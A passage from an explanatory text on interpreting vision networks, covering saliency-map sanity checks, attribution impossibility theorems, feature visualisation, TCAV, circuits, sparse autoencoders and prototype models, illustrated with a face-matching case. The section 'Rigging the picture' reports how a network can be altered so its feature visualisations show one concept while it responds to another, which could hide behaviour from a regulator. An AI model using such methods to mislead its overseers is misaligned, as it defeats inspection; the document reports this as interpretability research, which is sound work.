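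In all these cases the heat map only raised a suspicion, which the researchers confirmed by changing the picture or the training data and checking how the output changed. It also helped that a tag in a corner is easy to spot and plainly has nothing to do with horses. Lapuschkin's neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that padded the pictures to a square. The researchers missed this shortcut when they went through the heat maps by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts a large number of heat maps into groups.

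### Maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. They used a trained image classifier to make heat maps for a photograph of a bird. Then they replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, until the network had lost everything it had learned.

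The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps to get a sharper one. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original map almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible. This is because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image's features appear in the map whatever the network does.

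In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, much as it did for a properly trained network. They point out that an edge detector produces similar pictures. The untrained three-by-three filter described earlier would also draw a crisp outline of a face. A map that neatly traces the driver's features is therefore not evidence that the matcher used them.

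The method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used has some of this weakness. According to *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its maps still showed the structure of a bird after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. The finding about horses still holds, because it rests on experiments that cut out the tag and pasted it in. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified did respond to randomisation, but that the results depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

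### A false cue that nobody suspects

An engineer who checks a new model usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation by deliberately building shortcuts into models. In one task, a network estimated age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the false cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a picture switched the model's answer to the label linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

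The faulty model's heat maps highlighted the tag in pictures that contained it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the hand X-ray task, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. None of them reliably revealed the blurred background.

The same methods also highlighted the tag when the model was ignoring it. On a dog-breed task, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the normal one. Anyone looking at either map would have concluded that the model relied on the tag, which was false for the normal model. I think this is the most damaging result for heat maps as evidence.

 

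If the engineer doesn't know about the cue, the available pictures may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps of such pictures don't reveal the fault, and an experiment with 200 people in the same paper was also discouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their measures and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The published scores allow for this possibility, because with three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps only weakly resembled the normal model's. But an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with, and even a clear difference would not identify a tag that isn't in the picture.

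### What the theorems rule out

Better methods might seem to be the answer, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of them has a built-in limit. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the values for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
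- Linearity: if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would have had on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black baseline normally does. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the picture and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

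Under these assumptions, nobody can use the attribution alone to distinguish two kinds of model behaviour on images close to the picture more reliably than by guessing. In the paper's terms, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity. If a rule is guaranteed to detect a model's dependence on a pixel at least 90% of the time, its worst-case false-alarm rate on models that don't depend on that pixel is at least 90%.

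A model with one pixel shows why. Its score might be 0.6 at the pixel's actual brightness of 100 and 0.1 when the pixel is black. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.5, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at 100. The general proof also relies on the model's behaviour near the picture being independent of its behaviour further away. It keeps the behaviour near the picture fixed and adjusts the model further away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

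This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three standard sets of small images and checked whether attributions could predict how the output changed with individual pixels. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Predicting the effect of single pixels is hard, and maps of larger regions may do better, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

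Retraining a detector can change which features it relies on. A lorry's two headlights nearly always appear together, so one training run might produce a detector that relies mostly on the left one, and another run an equally accurate detector that relies on the right. A ranking that puts every feature in order and stays the same for both detectors must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. A heat map from a detector retrained this month may therefore be poor evidence about a strike that relied on last month's version.

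Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. Their example is whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to the watermark, with no false alarms.

### Testing the maps of current models

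Researchers check heat maps in a similar way. In a deletion test, they hide the regions ranked highest on the map and measure how far the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank picture and add those regions back. If the map is faithful, hiding or restoring a small part of the picture should change the score a lot.

Recent studies have applied these tests to models that take in a picture and answer in words. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) measured the probability that a model gave to the word naming an object in the picture. Hiding the tenth of the picture that a forerunner of Grad-CAM ranked highest cut that probability to roughly 42% of its original value in Qwen2-VL-2B, but only to about 85% in InternVL2.5-2B. Hiding the tenth ranked highest by the paper's new method cut it to about 30% in Qwen2-VL-2B.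 The maps may have been worse for InternVL2.5-2B, or that model may have had enough evidence left in the rest of the picture. Either way, a good result on one model doesn't show that the same method works on another.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) ran similar tests with 1,000 images from each of three collections, and also found that its new method matched or beat Grad-CAM and other older methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a specially built transformer, a newer type of network, and reports that the model's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

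These tests share a weakness with LIME and SHAP. If a grey square covers a lorry's cab, the picture is unlike anything in the training images, and the score may fall because of the square rather than the missing cab. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that results also depend on the size of the hidden patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted label or the correct one. Researchers can avoid the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining the model on pictures without the highlighted regions. The paper cites earlier work that did this and found that several methods performed close to a random ranking.

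Heat maps can also be made to mislead. Earlier work that the paper cites found that imperceptible changes to a picture can alter its map. An organisation that wants a reassuring map may not need to tamper with anything, since it can try several methods and baselines and publish the map it likes best. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, and make the maps independently, using the original image.

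### Changing the picture until the output flips

A counterfactual image uses a realistic change instead of the grey square. An engineer can train an image generator to produce only natural-looking changes, to avoid the barely visible pixel patterns mentioned earlier.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that judge whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. For each classifier, they trained generators to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Training rewarded versions that looked realistic, stayed close to the original, and changed only things that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. The researchers then discarded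 any pair for which the classifier did not give both answers.

Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, compared thousands of these images and noted what differed. The most common difference for all five classifiers was how dark the mark was, which doctors also consider. But the dermatologists also noted differences in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, and a pinker tint across the whole picture. To check the effect of tint, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs directly. A pinker tint made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested, so a change of lighting could affect a diagnosis.

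A heat map would probably have missed this, because a tint isn't confined to one part of an image. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, said in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heat maps are good enough for many uses but not for overlapping textures and tones.

Counterfactual images have their own limits. The dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and had words for, and the generator may change two things at once. Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards cancer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin colour or to dim light. Anyone using this method to find out why the police matcher returns so many false candidates for Black women would face the same difficulty. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal scans from real ones. This tests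 the generator's realism, but only running the classifier on the scans can show what changes its output.

DeGrave and colleagues could not audit some other skin classifiers because the developers declined to share the models' weights.

### What a heat map can establish about one match

Suppose the police give the bus driver a Grad-CAM map of his match, and the red area lies over a date stamp on his custody photograph. His expert covers the stamp with a patch of the surrounding background, and the similarity score drops from 0.96 to 0.70. Covering other areas of the same size hardly changes it. This shows that this output depended on the stamp, which gives the driver a strong reason to contest the match. Because the expert could use the map to choose where to test, she didn't have to try every part of the photograph.

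If the red area lies over his eyes, he learns much less. The same check can show that the score depended on that region, but not whether it depended on the shape of the eyes, their colour or a shadow across them. The map might also look the same if he were the shoplifter.

A sensible-looking heat map is little evidence that a network's output is right. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. The scores for the dog and the cat were practically zero, yet Grad-CAM maps for those two labels still marked the right animals. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to tampering. It also means that a map can mark the correct object for a label that the network scores near zero. Software also commonly rescales the colours of each map, so the strongest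 region appears red whether it changed the score a lot or barely at all.

The driver's expert could do her check only because she had the original photographs and could run the same version of the matcher that the police had used. A printout of the map alone would not have shown her whether the red area affected the score.

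## Can the inner features of a vision network be read?

A heat map can highlight the driver's eyes without showing what about them affected his score. If that information is anywhere, it is in the feature maps between the pixels and the score. Each filter, together with the feature map it produces, is called a unit. Burrell found no bars or loops in her small digit network, but researchers who examined larger vision networks unit by unit report many units that respond to things with ordinary names, such as wheels, fur and table lamps.

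Much of this work is on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Drawing a picture that excites one unit

Feature visualisation adjusts a picture to raise the output of one unit in a network, while keeping fixed the weights that training adjusts. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a version that starts with random noise and runs it through the network. The program computes the gradient of the unit's output with respect to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats the process for 2,560 steps.

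The edge filter from the lorry example, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, shows why this works. Brightening a pixel in the left column lowers the sum and brightening one in the right column raises it, so each step darkens the left and brightens the right. The process ends with black on the left, white on the right and a sum of 765, the highest this filter can give. The middle column keeps its original noise because its pixels don't affect the sum. Someone who had never seen the weights could tell from the picture that the filter responds to an edge between dark and light.

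In a deep network, the same procedure produces fine noise that excites the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. This noise is closely related to the adversarial patterns that fool classifiers. Researchers therefore constrain the picture. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also removes real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. Or they can have an image generator draw the picture, which gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network and which from the generator.

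Looking up the photographs that activate the unit most is simpler than optimising a picture, but it might not reveal whether the unit responds to trains or to rails, because photographs of trains usually contain rails too. In an optimised picture, every detail is there because it raised the unit's output or because the constraints favoured it.

A single picture can still give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. One unit's picture had eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers had the program produce several pictures that had to differ, some had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one photograph that excited it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The pictures for another unit, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e, showed cats, foxes and cars.

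### Rigging the picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make these pictures show anything. They took a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, with output *F*, and one that responds to doughnuts, with output *D*. They then trained a small classifier whose output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of synthetic picture that feature visualisation produces. From these they built a new unit *A*:

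*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

Let *k* be 1,000. If a photograph of a bird gives *F* = 8 and *D* = 3, the first part is max(0, 3 − 1,000), which is 0, and the second part is 8. So on photographs, *A* behaves like the feather unit. On a synthetic picture, *E* is 0, so the second part is 0 and *A* equals *D*. Visualising *A* will therefore produce a doughnut.

The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. They suggest that a company could use such methods to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator, though they think this may rarely be plausible.

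Their other experiment matters more for honest developers. If a synthetic picture of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in ordinary networks, using pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes for comparison. The synthetic pictures mostly took different paths through the network from the photographs. The researchers also proved that no one can guarantee that feature visualisation is reliable without already knowing a lot about the network.

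They still consider the pictures useful. A picture that excites a unit helps researchers guess what the unit does, and they can then test those guesses with real photographs. But people also have to interpret the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people often struggled to do so.

### Naming units automatically

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person looking at pictures with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Their program runs every image through the network and finds the level that a unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then treats the regions above that level as the unit's attempt to mark a concept, and compares them with the regions people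 marked:

overlap score = (area in both) / (area in either)

The areas are totals over the whole collection. The unit gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, wheels cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. Together they cover 28,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000/28,000, or about 0.07, and the unit counts as a wheel detector. Yet 80% of the area it marks isn't wheel, and it misses 90% of the wheel area. Some of the mismatch may come from stretching a coarse feature map over a detailed picture, but a reader who sees only the name "wheel" can't tell that there is a mismatch.

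The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers whether the names fitted units in AlexNet, an older classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Each worker saw 15 images, with highlights on the regions that activated the unit most strongly. The results below cover only units for which workers had agreed with a description written by a person.

| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Human descriptions accepted in a second check | Automatic names accepted |
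|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last of these layers, people accepted the automatic names for about 138 of the 256 units. Bau and colleagues point out that the method also can't give a unit a name that isn't on its list. If a military detector had a unit for camouflage netting and nobody had marked any netting, the unit would have no name or a wrong one.

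One experiment tested whether a network's single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. The researchers rotated the 256 outputs of the last layer, so that each new output was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and if the next layer reverses it, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the original units matched nameable concepts more often than random mixtures do. Two networks can therefore give identical answers on every picture while one is much harder to read than the other, and a buyer could not tell which one they had by testing accuracy.

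### Testing for a chosen concept

An investigator usually starts with a suspicion, for example that a detector trained mostly on winter footage uses snow as evidence of a truck. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called TCAV for testing such suspicions. The investigator collects pictures of snow (30 were enough in one of the paper's tests) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the outputs of one layer. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets of outputs with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to that boundary, *v*, is this layer's "snow" direction.

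Next, the program takes a photograph of a truck and computes the gradient of the truck score with respect to the layer's outputs. It multiplies the gradient by *v*, number by number, and adds the products to get the photograph's sensitivity to snow. The TCAV score is the share of truck photographs for which this sensitivity is positive.

With a layer of just two outputs, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8) and take four photographs:

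| Gradient of the truck score | Sensitivity to snow |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Only the sign matters, so sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.1 count the same.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

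TCAV scores for InceptionV1 and a later version of it showed that "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race and "apron" to the concept "female", though neither race nor gender was among the labels the networks had learned. The researchers also checked the method where they knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed how much each relied on the writing, and the TCAV scores closely matched those results. Fifty crowdworkers saw heat maps from two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the word mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

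The method helped explain a known error in a model that graded eye disease, which often rated mild cases as moderate. The model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

The direction depends on the example pictures. If the snow pictures are mostly of forests, the direction may partly represent trees. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, which ranked pinstripes highest. The score also describes a whole class. It could show that a detector tends to use snow as evidence of a truck, but the sensitivity may be negative for a particular photograph of a truck.

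### How windows and wheels make a car

The methods described so far name units or directions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain how the network combines them by studying circuits, which are small groups of units and the weights that connect them. One example is a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It takes its input from units in earlier layers, including some that respond to windows and others that respond to wheels, and the weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

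As an invented example, suppose the car unit covers an area with a top and a bottom row. The window unit has a weight of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and the wheel unit has the reverse.

| Picture | Sum | Output of the car unit |
|---|---|---|
| Car: windows of strength 4 at the top, wheels of strength 5 at the bottom | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 |
| The same car upside down | −4 − 5 = −9 | 0 |
| Tyre rack: wheels of strength 5 in both rows | −5 + 5 = 0 | 0 |

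"It responded because there were windows above wheels" is a reason in the ordinary sense, and it comes from the weights themselves.

Such an account can be tested, because it predicts how the output will change if someone edits the weights. In an even more demanding test, the researchers worked out how a family of units that respond to curves combines simpler curves and lines from earlier layers, then set all the weights by hand according to that account. The handmade units behaved much like the originals. The account was incomplete, since the real units also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers didn't understand.

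Reading these features is slow. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual units, and say that they had studied only a small part of one vision model. They also ran into a problem one layer after the car unit, where the car feature seemed to spread over several units that mostly responded to dogs. They suggested that a network has to represent more things than it has units, so it stores some of them as combinations of units, which they called superposition. Later layers can still tell whether a picture showed a car or a dog, as long as the two rarely appear together.

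If that is right, reading single units becomes much harder. When a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections.

### Pulling mixed features apart

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the outputs of one layer, *x*, and describes them with a much longer list of features, *f*, most of which should be zero for any one picture. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and adding up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, gives a reconstruction *x̂* of the original outputs. Training looks for features and directions that make this loss small over a very large number of inputs:

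loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the real outputs and the reconstruction, so it penalises a description that leaves something out. The second is the sum of the feature values, which cannot be negative, so it penalises a description that uses many features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The features stay mixed if λ is too low, while a λ that is too high gives a short description that no longer matches what the network computed.

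Suppose a layer has two units with outputs of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has a dog feature with the direction (1, 0), a cat feature with (0, 1) and a car feature with (0.6, 0.8). It can describe the outputs as 3 of dog plus 4 of cat, or as 5 of car, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is (3, 4). Both descriptions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, but with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours "car".

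The autoencoder's answer, a car, is usually right if cars are common and dogs rarely sit next to cats. But a photograph of a dog and a cat could produce exactly the same outputs, and the autoencoder would still identify a car. A method that relies on what usually appears together works worst on unusual pictures, which are often the ones that matter in a dispute.

Most of the prominent work with sparse autoencoders has been on language models. Anthropic (2023) applied them to a single-layer language model after concluding that neurons, the counterparts of a vision network's units, are not a natural basis for human understanding. Anthropic (2024) then scaled the method up to a much larger model.

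A list of nameable features is not enough to show that a method has found something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance matches, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Adebayo's test with scrambled networks showed the same weakness in some heat maps. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives, as TCAV partly does with its random pictures.

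### Were the units readable all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped discover the car circuit and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he had misread it. He says that nothing later in the network uses the supposed combination of dog units, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He thinks that most units that seem to have unrelated meanings started with one meaning and expanded into neighbouring ones.

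His evidence on vision comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. After that, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. The small ones had coarser units, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate units for specific cars.

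The explanation of a unit can change, even when the unit is among the most closely studied in any vision network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that unit 55, the one that produced cats, foxes and cars, was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. Cammarata, a co-author of that article, now says that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two explanations are incompatible, so a court that had relied on the first would now have reason to reopen the question.

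The figure that attracted most attention comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, if positive and negative outputs count separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He adds that the exact share depends on what counts as one thing. The other recent evidence is also about language models:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.
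- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what sets them off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would set off the neuron, compared with random text. They accept that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

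Cammarata's critics include Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models. He and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers can know that one unit responds to wheels and another to cars without knowing how the weights between them work, and there are far more weights than units.

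Even when every neuron has a name, an explanation of one output may involve many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has so many more neurons. If vision networks follow the same pattern, larger ones will have longer explanations.

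The optimistic case for vision rests mainly on retrained versions of one classifier. Those results are encouraging for anyone designing a new network, since ordinary design choices seem to have made a large difference. They are much weaker evidence about a face matcher or drone detector already in use, which may have the same faults as the original InceptionV1.

### From a catalogue to one match

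Suppose a vendor had a complete and correct catalogue for the bus driver's simplified matcher. The first of the matcher's three numbers measures how heavy the eyebrows are, and the second measures how square the jaw is. The camera picture was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the driver's photograph was (0.8, 0.6, 0), so eyebrows and jaw each contributed 0.48 to the score of 0.96. The driver could understand this and compare the two pictures himself. He still wouldn't know how many other men have heavy eyebrows and a square jaw, which an officer would need to know before treating the match as evidence against him.

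It is also hard to say how much the jaw mattered. If his expert sets the jaw number to zero in both lists, the score falls to 0.48. But if the matcher then rescales both lists to length 1, they become (1, 0, 0) and the score rises to 1. With several hundred numbers, removing one would change the score much less in either calculation, but the expert still has to say exactly what she removed and what the matcher did next, because "the match was due to his jaw" could mean either one.

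A real catalogue would be less reliable. Its names describe what usually activates a unit across thousands of pictures, which may not be what activated it in the driver's photograph. A unit named "square jaw" might have responded to a shadow under his chin, just as the fur unit responded to a spoon. To find out, the expert would have to lighten the shadow in the photograph and run the matcher again.

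Catalogues of a network's features are more useful before anyone has been arrested. OpenAI found units in CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, that respond to famous people, facial expressions, religious symbols and parts of the world. A police force planning to search footage with such a model would have good reason to ask what those units affect. The developer of the police matcher could use similar methods to investigate the matcher's high rate of false candidates for Black women, such as by checking whether the numbers that distinguish one white woman's face from another barely vary among Black women's faces. Finding such a fault would give many people grounds to challenge their matches, even if it didn't explain any individual match.

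The driver's expert couldn't do that check herself if she could only run the matcher and see its scores, because reading individual units requires the numbers inside the network. If the vendor offered pictures of the units instead, she couldn't tell whether they showed feathers or doughnuts.

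## Would models built to be readable, or that explain themselves in words, do better?

Heat maps and catalogues of units are both attempts to explain a network after it has been trained. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is the wrong approach for decisions that can put someone in prison. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should use models that are readable by design, so that a person can follow the model's steps without needing a second method to explain them.

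### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that are themselves models, such as the simple formula that LIME fits. If the formula agreed with the original model on every input, it could replace the original. Otherwise, it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of them.

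A simple model can also closely match a system's outputs while misdescribing how the system produces them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can closely imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant who read the formula would get a false account of how COMPAS reached the score.

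She complains that heat maps leave out too much. She shows two maps of one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simple substitutes for a whole model, but narrower statements about an opaque model can still be true. For example, "Covering the date stamp lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.70" is true, though it explains little about the bus driver's matcher.

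Rudin argues that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, at least for data that consist of meaningful facts, though many developers assume otherwise. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. She expects such cases because a limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. A model that is both readable and accurate is therefore likely, but not guaranteed for any particular task.

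Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid opaque models for some high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to apply to a police force buying a face matcher, since the force could ask every bidder for that accuracy figure.

Readable models are harder to build for photographs than for criminal records, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin accepts that readability needs a different definition for images. She proposes that models copy how experts explain what they see, by pointing at parts of a picture and saying what each part resembles.

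### Comparing parts with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, built a network on this idea called ProtoPNet. It identifies the species of a bird in four steps:

1. Ordinary filter layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The program measures the squared distance *d*² between every cell and each of 2,000 stored vectors called prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. It converts the distance to a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
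3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. For each species, it multiplies all the similarities by weights and adds them up. Before final adjustments, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others have −0.5.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the best match with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. If these were the only prototypes, the total would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for Brewer's sparrow.

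Nobody has to mark heads or wings in the training photographs. Training moves at least one cell of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species, and keeps cells away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so it can show the user that part of the photograph. The last step receives only the similarities between cells and prototypes, so they are the model's actual reasons for its answer.

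Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as ordinary networks on photographs cropped around the bird. Several ProtoPNets combined performed about as well as some of the best models, but combining them also multiplies the comparisons a person would have to read.

ProtoPNet's claim that one part "looks like" another may not match what a person sees. It treats two parts as similar if their vectors are close, and those vectors come from an ordinary opaque network. A person may see two heads where the network responded to two blurred green backgrounds, or may see no resemblance at all. One cell can also depend on much of the photograph, so the highlighted part may not contain what made the vectors close. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this with a method that measures how much properties such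 as colour, shape and texture matter to each prototype. That would help a user, but it adds an after-the-fact explanation to a model that was meant to be readable without one.

Prototypes also tend to duplicate one another, according to Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. Their method groups the internal features of large, already trained vision models to get a more varied set of parts for each class. They also propose scores for how distinct and comprehensive the parts are. More varied parts make the explanation more informative, but the user still has to trust the features behind them.

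### Naming the attributes first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) put attributes with ordinary names between the picture and the label. One network scores the attributes, and a smaller model computes the label from those scores alone. People choose the attributes beforehand and mark them in the training data.

Suppose a detector of this kind looks for missile launchers using three attributes, and finds this in a frame of drone video:

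| Attribute | Score | Weight | Contribution |
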